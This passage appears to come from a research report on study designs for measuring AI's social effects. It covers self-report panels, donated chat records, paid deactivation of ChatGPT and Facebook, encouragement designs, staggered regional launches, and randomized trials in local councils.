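Researchers could learn more from a panel by running trials inside it. If earlier surveys had identified the members who discuss politics with chatbots in ordinary life, researchers could assign a random part of the panel to a persuasive conversation and estimate its effect on those members. They would not need to multiply two averages from different samples.

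But panels depend on what people remember, and people can be wrong about their own use of AI. Two weeks after the experiment in which Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI, those who had taken the long break reported spending much less time with it than those who had taken the short one. ChatGPT account data from participants who agreed to share it showed no clear difference between the groups in messages or time. The account data covered fewer people, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed, but the self-reports alone would have suggested a lasting change of habit.

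A developer's records don't depend on users' memories and can cover millions of people. They measure exposure better than any survey, including how often a subject comes up and how long people stay on it. They don't show what users believe, what they do afterwards or how they compare with people who never use the product. The company also decides what outsiders may see. Researchers can bypass the company by asking users to donate their records, but this creates a selection problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, and only 237 (21%) provided chat histories. People with embarrassing chats are presumably less likely to share them.

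Developers can also run larger experiments than anyone else can. *Experiments in Social Media* (2019) recounts how Facebook randomly divided 61 million American users into three groups on the day of the 2010 elections. One group saw a reminder to vote, another saw the reminder with pictures of friends who had voted, and the third saw nothing. The messages produced an estimated 340,000 extra votes, or just over half a percentage point of turnout across all 61 million users. If turnout is about 40%, a trial would need around 120,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which is more than the institute's main trials had in total.

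Unlike persuasion trials, the Facebook experiment measured behaviour, and its subjects were using the product as usual. But Facebook's users were not a balanced sample of voters. The site was especially popular with young women, so even a neutral reminder to vote could have favoured one party, and one local contest that year was decided by one vote. A company that ran a similar experiment with a chatbot would face the same objection, as well as the consent problem raised by the Reddit experiment.

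### Paying people to stop

Taking AI away from people who already use it shows how their own use affects them. In the best-known precedent, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid about 35,000 users to deactivate one of the two platforms, some for the six weeks before the American vote and the rest for only one week. The longer break reduced political participation, mainly online. Its effects on polarisation, turnout and belief that the election was legitimate were close to zero, with narrow confidence intervals. A companion study found that people felt slightly better without the platforms, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

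This is strong evidence about how six weeks of access affects an individual, but weak evidence about what Facebook had done to American politics, because the people who left had already used it for years, and their friends, newspapers and politicians were still on it. If social media had made everyone more polarised by changing how politicians behave, the people who left and the people who stayed would have been affected equally.

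Zhao and colleagues borrowed the idea of giving the comparison group a short break, which makes people less likely to drop out or to guess what the researchers hope to find. Their experiment has the same limit, since participants gave up AI while their own colleagues kept using it. It was also selective, with 7,900 ChatGPT users screened to find 625 participants. But it produced one result that a trial with new users could not. The longer people had had a ChatGPT account, the more the break reduced their loneliness, whereas the time they spent on it each day made no difference. The experiment didn't randomize how long people had had their accounts, so early adopters may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if AI slowly replaces habits of asking other people.

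Not all participants follow their instructions. Among those who finished the study, 81% of the long-break group stayed off AI completely. The block worked only in the Chrome browser. The researchers could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but they would not have known if someone used a different assistant on a phone unless that person admitted it.

A weaker form of the design only encourages people to start or stop, for example with a free subscription, and leaves the choice to them. The effect of AI on those who respond is then:

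difference in average outcome between the groups ÷ difference in the share who use AI

Suppose a free subscription raises regular AI use from 30% to 50%, and average loneliness is 1 point higher in the group that received the offer. The estimated effect on the people who started using AI regularly because of the offer is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 points. This assumes that the subscription affects loneliness only by making people use AI. Encouragement can be cheap and realistic enough to use with a random sample of the whole population, but the division magnifies the uncertainty along with the effect. With 5,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error grows from about 1 point to about 5. The result also applies only to people whom a free subscription can sway, not to enthusiasts who would have paid anyway or people who refuse to use AI.

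### Launches that reach some places first

None of these designs shows what happens when a whole community gets a technology together. A staggered launch can. If a company releases a companion app in Scotland in March and in Wales in September, researchers can compare how the two change in between:

estimated effect = change in Scotland − change in Wales

Suppose an AI app is released in Scotland before Wales. If loneliness then rises by 3 points in Scotland and 2 points in Wales, the app's estimated effect is 1 point. This estimate includes people who never open the app but whose friends do, so it is much closer to an effect on society than anything a trial of individuals can measure. Facebook's release allowed a similar comparison, because it opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used the dates to estimate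 Facebook's effect and found that students' mental health worsened after it reached their college.

The comparison works only if Scotland and Wales would have changed by the same amount without the app. A factory closure in one of them could ruin it, and two places are too few to average out such accidents. Companies may also launch first where they expect the most interest. A bigger problem is that AI products usually reach most of the world within days, which leaves no place without the product to use as a comparison. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) traces the subjects of posts on a Reddit forum and compares them with the dates of product releases. Emotional engagement with ChatGPT became more prominent over time, apparently in large part because of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. The paper also proposes a system for tracking such changes as they happen. The system might give early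 warning of a new kind of use, but people who post on a forum about ChatGPT don't represent the public, and anything else that changed in the same month could look like an effect of the release.

Governments could create the missing comparison by drawing lots for the order in which sites receive an AI product. This would cost little, because a health service or school system rarely introduces a product at every site on the same day.

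### Trials inside organisations

Randomizing by workplace would also let researchers study institutions directly. In February 2026 the institute reported a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, on how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Productivity is relevant to who is needed, but workers who produce more can have either more or less say over the result.

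To measure human influence, researchers could recruit 40 local councils and give 20 of them, chosen at random, an AI system that recommends which bus routes to fund. After a year, every council would vote on new priorities, such as favouring villages over towns, and the researchers would record how far funding decisions changed in response. They could also plant errors in the files to see whether officials still catch them, and switch the system off for a week to see whether anyone can still do the work without it. If decisions followed the vote less closely in the councils with AI, people there would have lost some influence over bus funding, even if no resident's opinions had changed.

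Such a trial needs many organisations, and the number of staff in them overstates its effective size. A trial with 50 officials in each of 40 councils has 2,000 participants. But colleagues share managers and rules, and if their results have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated voters makes each group of 50 equivalent to about 8.5 independent people, and all 2,000 officials equivalent to about 340. Councils that volunteer may also be better run than others, and more likely to notice when a system stops following their instructions.

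Unlike councils, private firms compete with one another for customers, so in a trial, firms without AI might lose business to firms with it. The difference between the two groups would then depend on how many of their rivals the researchers had given AI. To test whether competition will force every firm to hand over its decisions, researchers would have to randomise whole markets, and a country has few markets that are separate enough to compare.
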